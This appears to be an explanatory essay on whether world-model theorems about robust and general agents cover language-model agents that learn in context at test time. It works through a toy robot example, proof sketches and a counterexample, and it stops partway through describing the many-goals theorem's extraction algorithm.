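# Do world-model theorems apply to agents that learn at test time?

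## What do the theorems claim, and what does it mean for an agent to learn at test time?

The premise of a world-model theorem is how well an agent performs, and the conclusion is that the agent's behaviour encodes information about how its environment works. An agent here is any system that receives inputs and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The best-known precursor is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that it establishes only that some optimal regulator exists whose action depends deterministically on the state of the system, which could be true of a trivial device. People often read it as proof of a stronger claim, that every good controller of a system must have a model of that system.

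The opposite view also has a long history. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps observing and reacting doesn't need an internal representation. Researchers at Google DeepMind published two theorems, in 2024 and 2025, that bear on this dispute. A small example can introduce the terms needed to understand them.

### A robot whose wires may be crossed

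A robot sits on a track of five cells, numbered from left to right. It starts in cell 3, its charger is in cell 5, and it has two buttons, "left" and "right". On most days the buttons work as labelled, but on the others a technician has crossed the wires, so pressing "right" moves the robot left.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each input the agent can receive. "Press the button that points towards the charger" is a policy. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the current environment. For example, the robot's history might be that it began in cell 3, pressed "right", and is now in cell 2.

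Regret is the shortfall between what an agent achieves and the informed optimum, the best result possible for an agent that knows the environment from the start. Suppose that a robot loses one point per press. On a day with crossed wires, a robot that knows the wiring presses "left" twice and reaches the charger, losing two points. A robot that does not know might press "right", land in cell 2, and then need three more presses even if it immediately infers that the wires are crossed. It loses four points, so its regret is two. A regret bound, written δ, guarantees that regret stays below a stated level in every environment or goal of a given set. Without information about the wiring, no deterministic policy can keep regret below two on both kinds of day, because its first press is wrong on one of them.

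Crossing the wires is a domain shift, which is a change in how the environment generates data. The theory models this change as an intervention on one of the environment's variables. If someone leaves the robot a note that reads "wires crossed today", the note is a domain label (written σ), an input that identifies the shift. With the label, the robot can get its first press right every time.

A world model is information sufficient to predict, within a stated error, what follows each action in each state. For the robot, it could be a table with ten entries, one for each button in each cell. A causal model is a world model that also specifies which variables influence which, and so predicts the effects of interventions. Suppose the robot also has a warning lamp that usually lights up when the wires are crossed. Records of past days would show that the two go together, but not which causes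 the other. If a visitor switches the lamp on by hand, the wires stay as they were. A robot that has the causal model and is told of the visitor's act ignores the lamp, while a robot that relies on the correlation reverses its buttons and drives away from the charger.

### The two results

The causal-model theorem of Richens and Everitt concerns an agent that faces many domain shifts and receives the label each time. In its narrow formal setting, the agent makes a single decision, which does not alter the environmental variables its payoff depends on. The robot fits if it sees the lamp, gets one press, and earns a point for moving the right way. The shifts include forcing a variable to a value (lamp on, wires crossed), remapping its values (a lamp that lights when it should be dark), and random mixtures of such changes. If the agent keeps its regret below δ for all of them, its choices are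 enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, apart from some finely tuned exceptions. The model's error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and is zero for an optimal agent.

Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment by making random decisions and observing the results. To make good decisions across many wards and treatments, the doctor needs to understand how the treatment acts on diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt describe adaptation as a combination of generalising from earlier training and re-training in the new environment, but they study only the generalising.

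In the many-goals theorem, the environment stays the same and the goals vary. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent observes the full state, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "visit cell 1, then the charger, then cell 1 again", or a choice between such sequences. Here δ is a failure rate, and the agent must succeed at every goal up to a certain number of steps with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. Any such agent's policy determines an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, and the approximation improves as the failure rate falls or the goals get longer. For agents that pursue only goals settled by the next step, the paper proves that success does not imply a model of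 the environment.

An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a broken machine itself or go and find an engineer. A competent robot picks the option more likely to work, so its choice is evidence about which option that is. Its choices across enough well-chosen dilemmas of this kind are sufficient to estimate the probabilities accurately.

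In both papers, "the agent has learned a model" means only that an outsider who could query the policy enough times could work out the model from its outputs. The theorems rule out a competent agent whose behaviour carries no such information. Richens and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the agent contains anything like a map, or consults one when it plans.

Richens and colleagues observe that in domains too complex to model in advance, no agent can be guaranteed a low failure rate on long tasks, and that therefore "some amount of online learning will be necessary". Many of today's agents learn this way, in an environment they have not seen before.

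### How an agent with frozen weights adapts

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a database, to carry out tasks over many steps. Training sets the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. The weights usually stay fixed after deployment, but the context changes. The context is the text the model receives before each action, including instructions, the record of the attempt so far, tool output, and documents found by search.

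Test-time adaptation is when a trained agent improves in an unfamiliar environment by using evidence gathered there. When the weights stay fixed and only the text or history fed to the model changes, this is in-context learning. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) write the policy of such an agent as π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>, C<sub>t</sub>), which is the probability of action a<sub>t</sub> given the current observation o<sub>t</sub> and the context C<sub>t</sub>, with the weights θ constant. They also require the context to carry evidence from which the model can change its later decisions in a direction relevant to the task, which excludes much ordinary prompting. The environmental changes they survey include action remapping, and the robot's crossed wires are a simple case of it.

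Space in C<sub>t</sub> is limited, so the scaffold selects what goes into it. The scaffold is the software around a language model that manages its context, memory, retrieval and tools. *SIA* (2026) defines it as the fixed part of an agent other than its weights, including the standing instructions and the code that passes the model's requests to tools. Even if the scaffold's code is fixed, the store it reads and writes can change. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), for example, the store has a memory for facts and preferences ("the figure title should be bold-typed") and a library of step-by-step procedures. A language model rewrites both from records of human activity, which changes the agent's behaviour without changing its weights.

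Learning at test time can greatly improve an agent's success rate. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, streams of tasks that shared an environment, which was a code repository, a suite of applications, a simulated laboratory or a database. They scored the agent on each task before it had any experience of that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. Replaying earlier attempts and their outcomes in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Also updating the weights by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%, so the design choice to keep the weights frozen lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points here. The agents with replayed experience looked things up less often, which fits the idea that they reused knowledge of the environment, but they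 also frequently skipped checks that the current task required. A higher score does not show that the agent has a model of the repository or the database, because imitating a successful attempt at a similar task would also help.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested an external memory on customer-service tasks for a simulated bank. Their baseline agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing from one trial to the next. When the agent could store lessons based only on whether it had succeeded or failed, the single-trial success rate of the model Mistral Large rose to 1.6 times the baseline. When it also received corrections after failures, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for the company that makes the memory system. More importantly, each task appeared four times and a correction gave the verified sequence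 of actions for that task, so part of the gain came from recalling an answer. The comparison still separates two kinds of retrieval. Searching a fixed collection gives an agent information that was already there, perhaps including something close to a domain label, as when the robot finds the technician's note in a service log. Writing lessons down and reading them later lets the agent accumulate evidence of its own.

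The learner is the system before it has any evidence from the new environment. The adapted agent is the same system together with the context and memory it has built up by a given moment. For example, the robot is a learner before its first press. Once it has recorded "pressed right, moved left", it is an adapted agent with the same weights.

### From look-up table to adaptive agent

Systems differ in how closely they fit their behaviour to their current situation. A look-up table is at one extreme, because training fixes its list of situations and responses. An idealised agent is at the other, continually modelling its circumstances and working out what to do in those specific circumstances. In-context learners such as language models fall in between, because a few examples or a little feedback can change what they do, but they also rely heavily on patterns from training. Humans are closer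 to the ideal, though they still act from habit and instinct much of the time.

On the track, the look-up table's entry for a charger to the right is "press right", which sends the agent into the left-hand wall whenever the wires are crossed. In that case, an in-context learner presses right once, sees that it moved left, and switches to the left button. The idealised agent would start with a probability that the wires are crossed and count the information from a press as part of that press's value.

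There is an informal argument for why a system would need to move along this range. If similar situations call for similar actions, a table does well as long as every new situation is close to a stored entry. But memory is finite, and in a varied enough environment most situations will be far from every entry. Copying the nearest one then stops working, and the system does better if it first estimates what situation it is in. Letting the table add entries from its own experience postpones this problem, provided it gets feedback on which actions went well. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, the verdicts provided that feedback.

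The argument depends on memory being limited, because an unlimited table with an entry for every possible history could reproduce the behaviour of any agent, including the idealised one. So the range from table to ideal agent describes how a finite system arrives at its behaviour. It does not settle which policies count as "fixed", a word that is ambiguous in ordinary usage.

### Two senses of "fixed policy"

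People call a policy fixed when it always maps the same current state to the same action. This report calls such a policy a fixed state rule. An example is "in cell 3 with the charger in cell 5, press right." In a given state, the rule gives the same response on the hundredth press as on the first, whatever has happened in between, and if the wires are crossed it never reaches the charger.

People also call a policy fixed when it is a fixed map from whole histories to actions. We can call this a fixed history rule. For example, the robot's rule might be to press the button that points towards the charger and, if a press ever moves it the wrong way, to use the opposite button from then on. This rule doesn't change during the day, but in cell 4 it produces "right" on a normal day and "left" after a morning of crossed wires. One unchanging function π(a | h, s) of the past h and the present state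 s therefore contains many state rules π<sub>h</sub>(a | s), one for each past. The learner before any evidence has arrived is π, and the adapted agent is π<sub>h</sub>.

When a language-model agent with frozen weights learns in context, only its rule for choosing actions from its history stays fixed. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that a history-dependent policy "effectively functions as an RL algorithm", because both take in the complete history and output an action. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial, error and reward. Many of the systems they survey can learn in context because of meta-training, which is training across many environments so that the system learns how to adapt to a new one. It is less certain what the network computes when it adapts. It may run something like a general learning algorithm, but Moeini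 and colleagues also report a more modest hypothesis about the earlier systems, that the network identifies which training task the new one resembles and then behaves as if it were in that task.

The same reasoning covers agents that update their weights after deployment. If the description of the system includes the update procedure, the whole system is again a fixed map from histories to actions. For a scaffolded agent, the model and the rules for storing, selecting and discarding text together form the fixed map. If the scaffold drops the record of the crossed wires, the model acts as though it had never discovered them.

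The two DeepMind papers treat histories differently. Richens and colleagues define a policy as a map from histories and goals to actions, which includes policies that depend only on the current state. An agent that learns in context with frozen weights therefore counts as an agent under their definition. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the policy takes the current observations and the domain label. They argue in a footnote that the theorem also covers an agent that infers the label, provided it still satisfies the regret bound. The robot's first press, made before it has any evidence about the label, may break a tight bound, even though every later press satisfies it. Do the theorems need a policy that is good from the start, or one that becomes good once it has a history? If the latter, does the world model that the theorems say the agent must have belong to the frozen weights alone, or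 to the weights and the history together?

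## What does the causal-model theorem require when nobody tells the agent what has changed?

The causal-model theorem is about a family of policies, one for each domain shift, and its proof does not depend on where those policies come from. An agent might arrive at the right policy for a shift because it received a domain label or because it collected data after the shift. The theorem covers both cases, but the causal model is in a different place in each because of the theorem's assumptions and how its proof extracts a model from behaviour.

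### The assumptions

Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network. This is a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, together with a table for each variable that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, D, and receives a utility, U, which depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Every variable has finitely many values, and the network includes every common cause of its variables.

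The theorem rests on two assumptions about the task. The task must be unmediated, meaning that the decision doesn't change the other variables that affect the payoff. Labelling a photograph is unmediated, because the label doesn't change what the photograph shows, but driving a car is not. The task must also have domain dependence, meaning that there are at least two probability distributions over the variables for which no single policy is optimal under both. Otherwise an agent could follow one policy everywhere and still be optimal. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, note that in such trivial cases optimality implies robustness, so the agent doesn't need to learn any causal structure.

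The theorem's shifts include forced values and remappings. Both are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f is a fixed function that does not depend on any other variable. Richens and Everitt use only local interventions because a proof that used more elaborate ones could assume part of the causal graph it was meant to recover. For example, an intervention that makes Y depend on X is possible only if Y is not already a cause of X. The set Σ of all random mixtures of local interventions is very large. Its members can produce any probability distribution over the variables, and some hide observations from the agent.

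Theorem 1 assumes that an investigator has, for every shift σ in Σ, a policy π<sub>σ</sub> that is optimal after that shift. Together, these policies determine the causal graph and all the probability tables for the variables upstream of the utility, except in finely tuned environments. In one such environment, X affects only the spread of Y, and the utility is D + Y. Changing X then never changes the best decision, so no decision carries information about X.

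Theorem 2 assumes that the agent's regret is at most δ instead of assuming that the agent is optimal, so the recovered model is approximate. The model's graph contains no false arrows, but it may omit arrows whose effects are about as small as δ. Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that anyone with a causal model whose tables are accurate to within a small ε can compute a policy for any given shift, with regret that grows in proportion to ε.

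To apply the theorems to an agent, Richens and Everitt write its policy as π(d | pa<sub>D</sub>, σ), the probability of decision d given the observations pa<sub>D</sub> and the label σ. Each value of σ gives a different policy, so this one fixed function contains the whole family of policies that the theorems need.

### How an agent's switching points reveal its environment

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, gives an informal argument for why the result should hold. An agent that keeps its utility high despite all sorts of disturbances must take account of how the direct causes of utility affect that utility. It must also take account of what affects those causes, and so on upstream.

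The proof turns this into a measurement. In a worked example from Ceriscioli and Mohan, an agent guesses the value of a hidden binary variable, A, and earns 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. A depends on another binary variable, B. The probability that A is 0 is 0.7 when B is 0 and 0.1 when B is 1. The investigator doesn't know these probabilities, or whether B influences A at all, but knows the utility function, can apply any shift, and can see the agent's guesses.

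The investigator starts by forcing B to 0, and an optimal agent guesses that A is 0. This shows only that the probability of A being 0 is above 1/2. To find its value, the investigator mixes two interventions, forcing B to 0 with probability q and forcing A to 1 otherwise. If the true probability is 0.7, then A is 0 with probability 0.7q under the mixture. The agent therefore guesses 0 when 0.7q is above 1/2 and 1 when it is below, switching at q = 5/7. The investigator can locate the switch by trying many random values of q and counting how often the agent guesses 1, then divide 1/2 by 5/7 to get 0.7.

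Repeating the procedure with B forced to 1 gives a probability of 0.1. Since 0.7 and 0.1 differ, B influences A. In a larger network, the investigator also forces the other variables through which B might affect A, so any difference that remains must come from a direct arrow. Once A's table is complete, the investigator can calculate how a change in one of A's causes would affect the utility, and can therefore apply the same method to those causes.

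An imperfect agent makes the estimate less precise. If its regret bound is 0.1, it can make the worse guess whenever the two guesses differ by no more than 0.1 in expected utility. In this example, the switch could then fall anywhere between about q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, and the investigator's estimate of the probability would lie between 0.64 and 0.78 instead of being exactly 0.7. With a loose enough bound the method fails, because, as Richens and Everitt point out, a random policy can satisfy a large regret bound without the agent having learned anything.

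A simulation also tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent knew the best decision after each shift, but chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound. With a bound equal to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the procedure still found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that an agent's decisions can reveal causal structure even when some of them are suboptimal. But the simulation built its agent from the true model of each environment, so it doesn't show how often trained agents satisfy the theorem's premise. Choosing between two possible graphs is also much easier than recovering a large one.

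### When the agent's action changes the environment

Few agents face purely unmediated tasks. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption of an unmediated task could be dropped, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem without it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls a sprinkler. It knows the month but not whether it will rain, and it earns a reward for wet grass minus a penalty for using water. The task is mediated because the agent's decision affects the grass, which affects the reward.

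Their method uses the same switching points. In their version, the guessing game is a mediated task because the agent's guess influences B. Forcing B to a value removes this influence, so the arithmetic is the same as in the unmediated case.

In the workshop version, the extension requires the investigator to know which variables the decision directly affects and the exact probabilities of those effects. The procedure takes these immediate effects of the agent's action as input and recovers everything else. The requirement is weaker for tasks that unfold over time, modelled as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), where actions alter a state that the agent sees only in part. The investigator then needs to know only the effects that occur within the same time step, and can recover how the state and action at one step lead to the state at the next.

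For POMDPs, the basic method also assumes that the transition probabilities stay constant. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm's irrigation system. Judging from two consecutive days in the rainy season, irrigation would seem to have no effect on soil moisture, but it does have one in the dry season. If the transition probabilities change over time, the investigator needs either policies that respond correctly to interventions on time itself, or a separate family of policies for each pair or interval of steps.

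These proofs use optimal policies, which is a more serious limitation for agents that learn at test time. Both the workshop paper and a shorter version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describe regret-bounded policies as work in progress. An agent that learns from finite data will usually make mistakes in some domains. Theorem 2 is more useful for such an agent because it tolerates small regret, but it covers only unmediated tasks.

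### An agent with neither a label nor data

Richens and Everitt argue that their theorem also covers agents that receive no label. They write that adapting to a known shift is strictly easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge necessary for the easier task is also necessary for the harder one. A footnote gives two supporting arguments. The first concerns an agent that satisfies the regret bound without seeing the label σ. If the agent receives σ as an extra input and ignores it, its behaviour doesn't change, so it still satisfies the bound, and its policy now has the form π(d | pa<sub>D</sub>, σ). The second argument covers an agent that infers the label and still satisfies the bound.

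Both arguments are valid, but they assume an agent that already satisfies the bound. If an agent has no label and no information from the new domain beyond its current observations, its policy is π(d | pa<sub>D</sub>), which is the same function after every shift. Domain dependence guarantees that there are two distributions for which no such function is optimal under both, and Σ contains shifts that produce each of them. The agent therefore has positive regret in at least one of those domains.

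With finitely many observations and decisions, the possible policies form a closed and bounded set, and regret varies continuously over it. The worst-case regret therefore has a minimum, which is greater than zero because no policy achieves zero regret in both domains. If δ is below this minimum, no agent without a label or data satisfies the bound, so the argument about discarding the label is still correct but applies to no such agent.

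In the guessing game, the floor on worst-case regret is very high. One shift forces A to 0, and another forces it to 1. An agent that guesses 1 with probability p has a regret of p after the first shift and 1 − p after the second, so its worst-case regret is at least one half. An agent that flips a coin achieves exactly one half, but it behaves identically at every value of q, so it has no switching point for the investigator to find.

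A richer observation can lower the floor on regret but cannot remove it. The agent's observations before its decision are some evidence about the domain. For example, a robot that sees its warning lamp has a clue about whether its wires are crossed. But domain dependence is already a claim about policies that use the available observations. If a single rule for responding to the lamp worked in every domain, the task would not be domain dependent.

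Even with a perfect causal model, the agent has to know which shift has occurred, because Theorem 3 turns the model into a good policy for a given shift. A robot with a complete wiring diagram, but no technician's note and no chance to test a button, still has to guess. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) handles this uncertainty by starting from a causal model and having the planner maintain a joint belief over states and domains. This raises the separate question of what an agent has to remember to keep such a belief up to date. If the domain is unlabelled, the agent has to get information about it from the domain itself.

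### What data from the new domain supplies

The formal definitions allow such data. In their proofs, Richens and Everitt use a "policy oracle", a map from each shift σ to a policy π<sub>σ</sub>. They explain in an appendix that they specify the policy but not the data it is based on, because in some settings the agent receives new data from each domain and adjusts its policy.

This partly answers the question about the robot's first press. The regret bound applies to π<sub>σ</sub>, the policy that results from adaptation, and does not limit mistakes made while adapting. If the robot tests a button before the decision that counts, a wrong press during the test does not violate the bound.

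One of the paper's own examples is a doctor who learns by trial and error. The doctor treats patients who may have either of two diseases, neither of which is directly observable, and decides whether to give them pain relief. After an intervention that changes the diseases, such as a cure for one of them, the doctor adapts by choosing treatments at random and observing the symptoms. An investigator who watches how the doctor's policy changes after each intervention can work out how common the diseases are, how often they occur together, and which causes the other. Unlike the doctor who moves to a new ward and cannot experiment, this doctor needs only to compare average symptoms with and without pain relief, and could do this without knowing that either disease exists.

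In the paper's discussion of transfer learning, this information comes from data. Let D<sub>S</sub> be the training data from the source domains, and let D<sub>σ</sub> be the data available from a target domain σ. Suppose that an algorithm takes these data and returns a policy that satisfies the regret bound in that domain. Each policy is then a function of the data, and the policies for all the domains determine the causal model, so the causal model must be identifiable from D<sub>S</sub> together with the sets D<sub>σ</sub> for every σ in Σ.

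The paper illustrates this with an example in which Y causes X and the agent has to predict Y from X. Even unlimited source data give only the joint distribution of X and Y, which is generally compatible with either variable causing the other. Without target data, the causal direction has to be identifiable from that distribution alone, which is impossible without further assumptions. If the agent receives values of X from the target domains, the direction is identifiable in principle, because intervening on Y changes the distribution of X only if Y causes X.

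In the robot example, let X be the lamp and Y the wiring. Suppose that the wires are crossed on half of all days, and that the lamp matches the wiring on 80% of days, meaning it is lit when the wires are crossed and dark when they are not. Crossed wires might send current to the lamp, or the lamp might draw current through a relay that crosses the wires. The records of past days would look the same either way.

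| Domain | If the wires control the lamp | If the lamp controls the wires |
|---|---|---|
| Original workshop | Lamp lit on 50% of days. Best policy: believe the lamp | Lamp lit on 50% of days. Best policy: believe the lamp |
| Someone crosses the wires every day | Lamp lit on 80% of days. Best policy: assume crossed wires | Lamp lit on 50% of days. Best policy: assume crossed wires |
| Someone reverses the lamp's state | Lamp lit on 50% of days. Best policy: believe the opposite of the lamp | Lamp lit on 50% of days. Best policy: believe the lamp |

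The last row shows why a robot without a causal model needs more than a label. Even with a note saying that someone has reversed the lamp, it can't tell whether to follow the lamp's signal or do the opposite. The right choice succeeds on 80% of days and the wrong one on 20%, so a mistake lowers expected utility by 0.6. The second row shows how target data can resolve this uncertainty. If the lamp is lit on 80% of the days when someone has deliberately crossed the wires, then the wires control the lamp.

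But the evidence that settles the arrow's direction comes from one domain, and the decision that depends on that direction arises in another. A robot that has seen only the original workshop and the one with the reversed lamp would find the lamp lit on half the days in both, whichever way the arrow points. Being able to identify the causal model from the pooled data of every domain is therefore necessary for low regret in all of them, but it is not sufficient for an agent that has data only from its current domain.

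With better data from that one domain, the agent would not need to answer the causal question. Suppose the robot sees a few dozen records from the workshop with the reversed lamp, each showing the state of both the lamp and the wiring. If the two usually match, the robot should act on the lamp's reading, and if they usually differ, it should do the opposite. It can choose well without learning which one controls the other, or even that someone has reversed anything.

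### The path from shift to policy runs through the environment

When an agent learns from target data, Theorem 2 implies that the learner and the environment together determine the causal model, but it implies nothing about the learner alone. Richens and Everitt do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions. For an agent with a label, the path from shift to policy lies entirely inside the agent. For an agent that learns from target data, the shift changes the environment, the environment generates D<sub>σ</sub>, and the learner turns D<sub>σ</sub> into a policy. Theorem 2 applies to this whole path, including the part that runs through the environment.

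The sample D<sub>σ</sub> is random, so the same shift can lead to different policies. Averaging over the possible samples gives a single policy for each shift. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the agent's decisions, so a bound on the learner's expected regret also applies to the regret of this average policy. The average policies then satisfy the premise of Theorem 2. Calculating them requires the probability of each sample in each domain, which is information about the environment.

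As a simple example, a learner has to guess a hidden binary variable Y, with a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Before guessing, it receives n independent samples of Y from the current domain, and it guesses whichever value occurred more often. It has no label for what has changed and no source data.

Let p be the probability that Y is 1 in the current domain, and let g = |2p − 1| be the margin by which the likelier value leads. Guessing the less likely value costs g in expected utility. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent samples strays from its expected value, implies that the majority is wrong with probability at most e<sup>−ng²/2</sup>. The expected regret is therefore at most

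g · e<sup>−ng²/2</sup>.

This expression is largest when g = 1/√n, where it equals e<sup>−1/2</sup>/√n, or about 0.61/√n. With 100 samples, expected regret is therefore at most 0.061 in every domain. The rule works because the learner is likely to guess wrong only when the split is nearly even, and a wrong guess then causes little regret. If the split is 51 to 49, the learner will often guess wrong, but each mistake adds only 0.02 to regret. If it is 75 to 25, a mistake adds 0.5, but mistakes are so rare that the bound on expected regret is about two in a million. Any bound above zero is achievable with enough samples, and a bound of 0.01 takes about 3,700.

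The learner therefore satisfies the theorem's premise without a label, so an investigator can extract a causal model from its behaviour. In the game where B influences A, suppose the learner takes a majority vote over 100 samples of A after each shift. The investigator again forces B to 0 with probability q and A to 1 otherwise. At q = 0.6 the learner guesses 1 about 95% of the time, and at q = 0.85 it guesses 0 about as often. The change is gradual but centres on q of roughly 5/7, and the investigator uses this value to recover a probability of about 0.7.

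That number cannot have come from the voting rule, because the investigator would recover about 0.2 if the same learner entered an environment where A is 0 with probability 0.2 when B is 0. A rule that performs well, unchanged, in environments with different causal models cannot contain information about which of those models is true. By contrast, Theorem 2 implies that a labelled agent's single function π(d | pa<sub>D</sub>, σ) cannot have very low regret after every shift in two environments with the same variables and utility function but substantially different causal models, because its behaviour would have to determine both models.

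The adapted agent (the rule plus the 100 samples) contains more than the learner does, but still falls far short of a causal model. Its tally might show that A is usually 0 in this domain, but not whether someone forced B to 0 or interfered with A directly. The tally also can't be used to predict what the next intervention will do. If the agent moved to another domain and could not collect new samples, it would again follow one policy regardless of the shift, and its worst-case regret would be at least one half.

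This also shows that the claim about known and unknown shifts does not extend to every agent that learns at test time. Adapting to a known shift is easier if everything else is equal. But the voting learner doesn't have the σ that the theorem's labelled agent is given, and it does have target data, which the labelled agent lacks. It can adapt to unknown shifts by tallying votes, with none of the causal knowledge that a labelled agent needs. The claim holds if "the agent" means the learner together with its supply of data from every domain, as in the transfer-learning result, but no learner in a single domain has all of that data. A learner that visited many domains and kept its records might eventually have enough data to work out the causal model, provided that the records also showed which shift had produced which data.

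### How much the example proves

The voting learner is a counterexample to the claim that a learner with low regret after every shift must contain a causal model. It is not a realistic design for a capable agent, since it sees 100 samples with the correct answers before it has to guess, and its task has only one unknown. If it had to start guessing immediately and learned the true value after each guess, its average regret over the first 100 guesses could be about twice as high, with an upper bound of roughly 0.12.

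The learner also needs much more data as the task becomes more complicated. Suppose the best guess depends on what the agent observes, and there are m possible observations. A learner that assumes nothing about how these are related must hold a separate vote for each one. Its regret bound becomes roughly 0.61√(m/n), where n is the total number of samples. Twenty binary observations have about a million combinations, so keeping the bound at 0.061 would take about 100 million samples. A doctor in a new ward will never see that many patients. Prior knowledge of how the variables are related can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, so a learner with limited data may need such knowledge in practice, even though the theorem doesn't require it.

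For a language-model agent with frozen weights, the weights and the scaffold's fixed code correspond to the voting rule, and the transcripts, test results and error messages in its context correspond to D<sub>σ</sub>. Good performance after the agent has collected this evidence is compatible with either kind of learner. A more informative test would be to describe each of many shifts to the agent and score its first decision, before it has any data from the new domain. Low regret over a wide enough range of shifts in an unmediated task would mean that the agent had the causal information before it entered the new domain, either in its weights or in general documents that the scaffold supplies in every domain. The description would have to specify the change and leave the agent to work out the response. For example, a note to the robot could read "the wires are crossed" but not "press left",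 because the robot could obey the second note without a model of the wiring.

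## What does the many-goals theorem require of an agent that starts out ignorant?

The causal-model theorem allows for learning because its regret bound applies to the policy an agent ends up with after each shift. The many-goals theorem of Richens and colleagues allows less, because it measures success from the agent's first action in the environment. The goals used in its proof make that action commit the agent to a prediction about how the environment works, so an agent that learns at test time has to make the prediction before it has any evidence.

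### The environment, the goals and the failure rate

The theorem models the environment as a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function P<sub>ss′</sub>(a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on s and a. The theorem requires a fully visible state, constant transition probabilities, a route from every state to every other, finitely many states, and at least two actions. Many real tasks break one of these conditions. For example, an agent that deletes a database with no backup has no route back to its earlier state.

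On any single day, the robot on the track satisfies them all. Suppose its motor is now unreliable, so each press moves it in the direction set by that day's wiring with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. Pressing "right" in cell 3 then leads to cell 4 with probability 0.9 on a normal day and 0.1 on a day with crossed wires. The state the robot sees is its cell, and the wiring is part of the transition function, so a normal day and a crossed day are two different environments.

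A goal is built from sub-goals, each of which specifies some states or actions and a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. "Eventually reach cell 1, be in cell 2 at the next step, then eventually reach the charger" is a sequence of three sub-goals, so its depth is 3. A composite goal contains several such sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. If the robot reaches cell 1 and its next press fails to take it to cell 2, it has failed that whole sequence, even if a later press succeeds.

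The agent is a policy π(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>; ψ), which chooses an action given the history h<sub>t</sub> and the goal ψ. For simplicity, Richens and colleagues consider only deterministic policies. In-context learners fit this definition, with the goal as the instruction in their context. The difficulty for them comes from the performance condition, which is Definition 5 in the paper. For every goal ψ of depth at most n, the agent must satisfy

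P(ψ achieved | π, s<sub>0</sub>) ≥ (1 − δ) · max<sub>π′</sub> P(ψ achieved | π′, s<sub>0</sub>),

where s<sub>0</sub> is the state at time 0 and the maximum is over all policies, including those tailored to this particular environment. An agent with δ = 0.2 achieves every goal at least 80% as often as the informed optimum.

Theorem 1 states that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

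|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of depth n = 201, the error is at most 0.053 if δ is 0.1 and at most 0.16 if δ is 0.9. With δ still at 0.9, increasing the depth to 20,001 lowers the bound to 0.016. An agent that usually fails at very long goals can therefore still reveal an accurate model, provided that its chance of success never falls below a tenth of the best achievable. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n. The bound is much less informative about rare transitions, which an imperfect agent may never have to learn about. An error of 0.01, for example, is small relative to a probability of 0.5 but larger than a probability of 0.001.

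### Reading a probability from an agent's opening moves

The proof of Theorem 1 is an algorithm that an investigator can use to extract the transition function one probability at a time, for example the probability that "right" takes the robot from cell 3 to cell 4.

1. Choose a number of attempts, say N = 10, and a threshold k. An attempt consists of getting to cell 3 and pressing "right", and it succeeds if the robot lands in cell 4.
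2. Give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can open with "right" and then make ten attempts of which at most k succeed, or it can open with "left" and then make ten attempts of which more than k succeed.
3. Record the robot's opening press and ignore everything after it.
4. Repeat with other values of k to find k\*, the smallest threshold at which the robot opens with "right".
5. Estimate the probability as (k\* − ½)/N.

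The opening press commits the robot to one alternative, and it can't then influence how many attempts succeed. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The best policy therefore opens with whichever alternative is more likely, and switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches the median number of successes. With ten attempts on a normal day, the chance of at most eight successes is 26% and the chance of at most nine is 65%, so an optimal robot switches at k = 9 and the estimate is 0.85. With 100 attempts, it switches at k = 90 and the estimate is 0.895.

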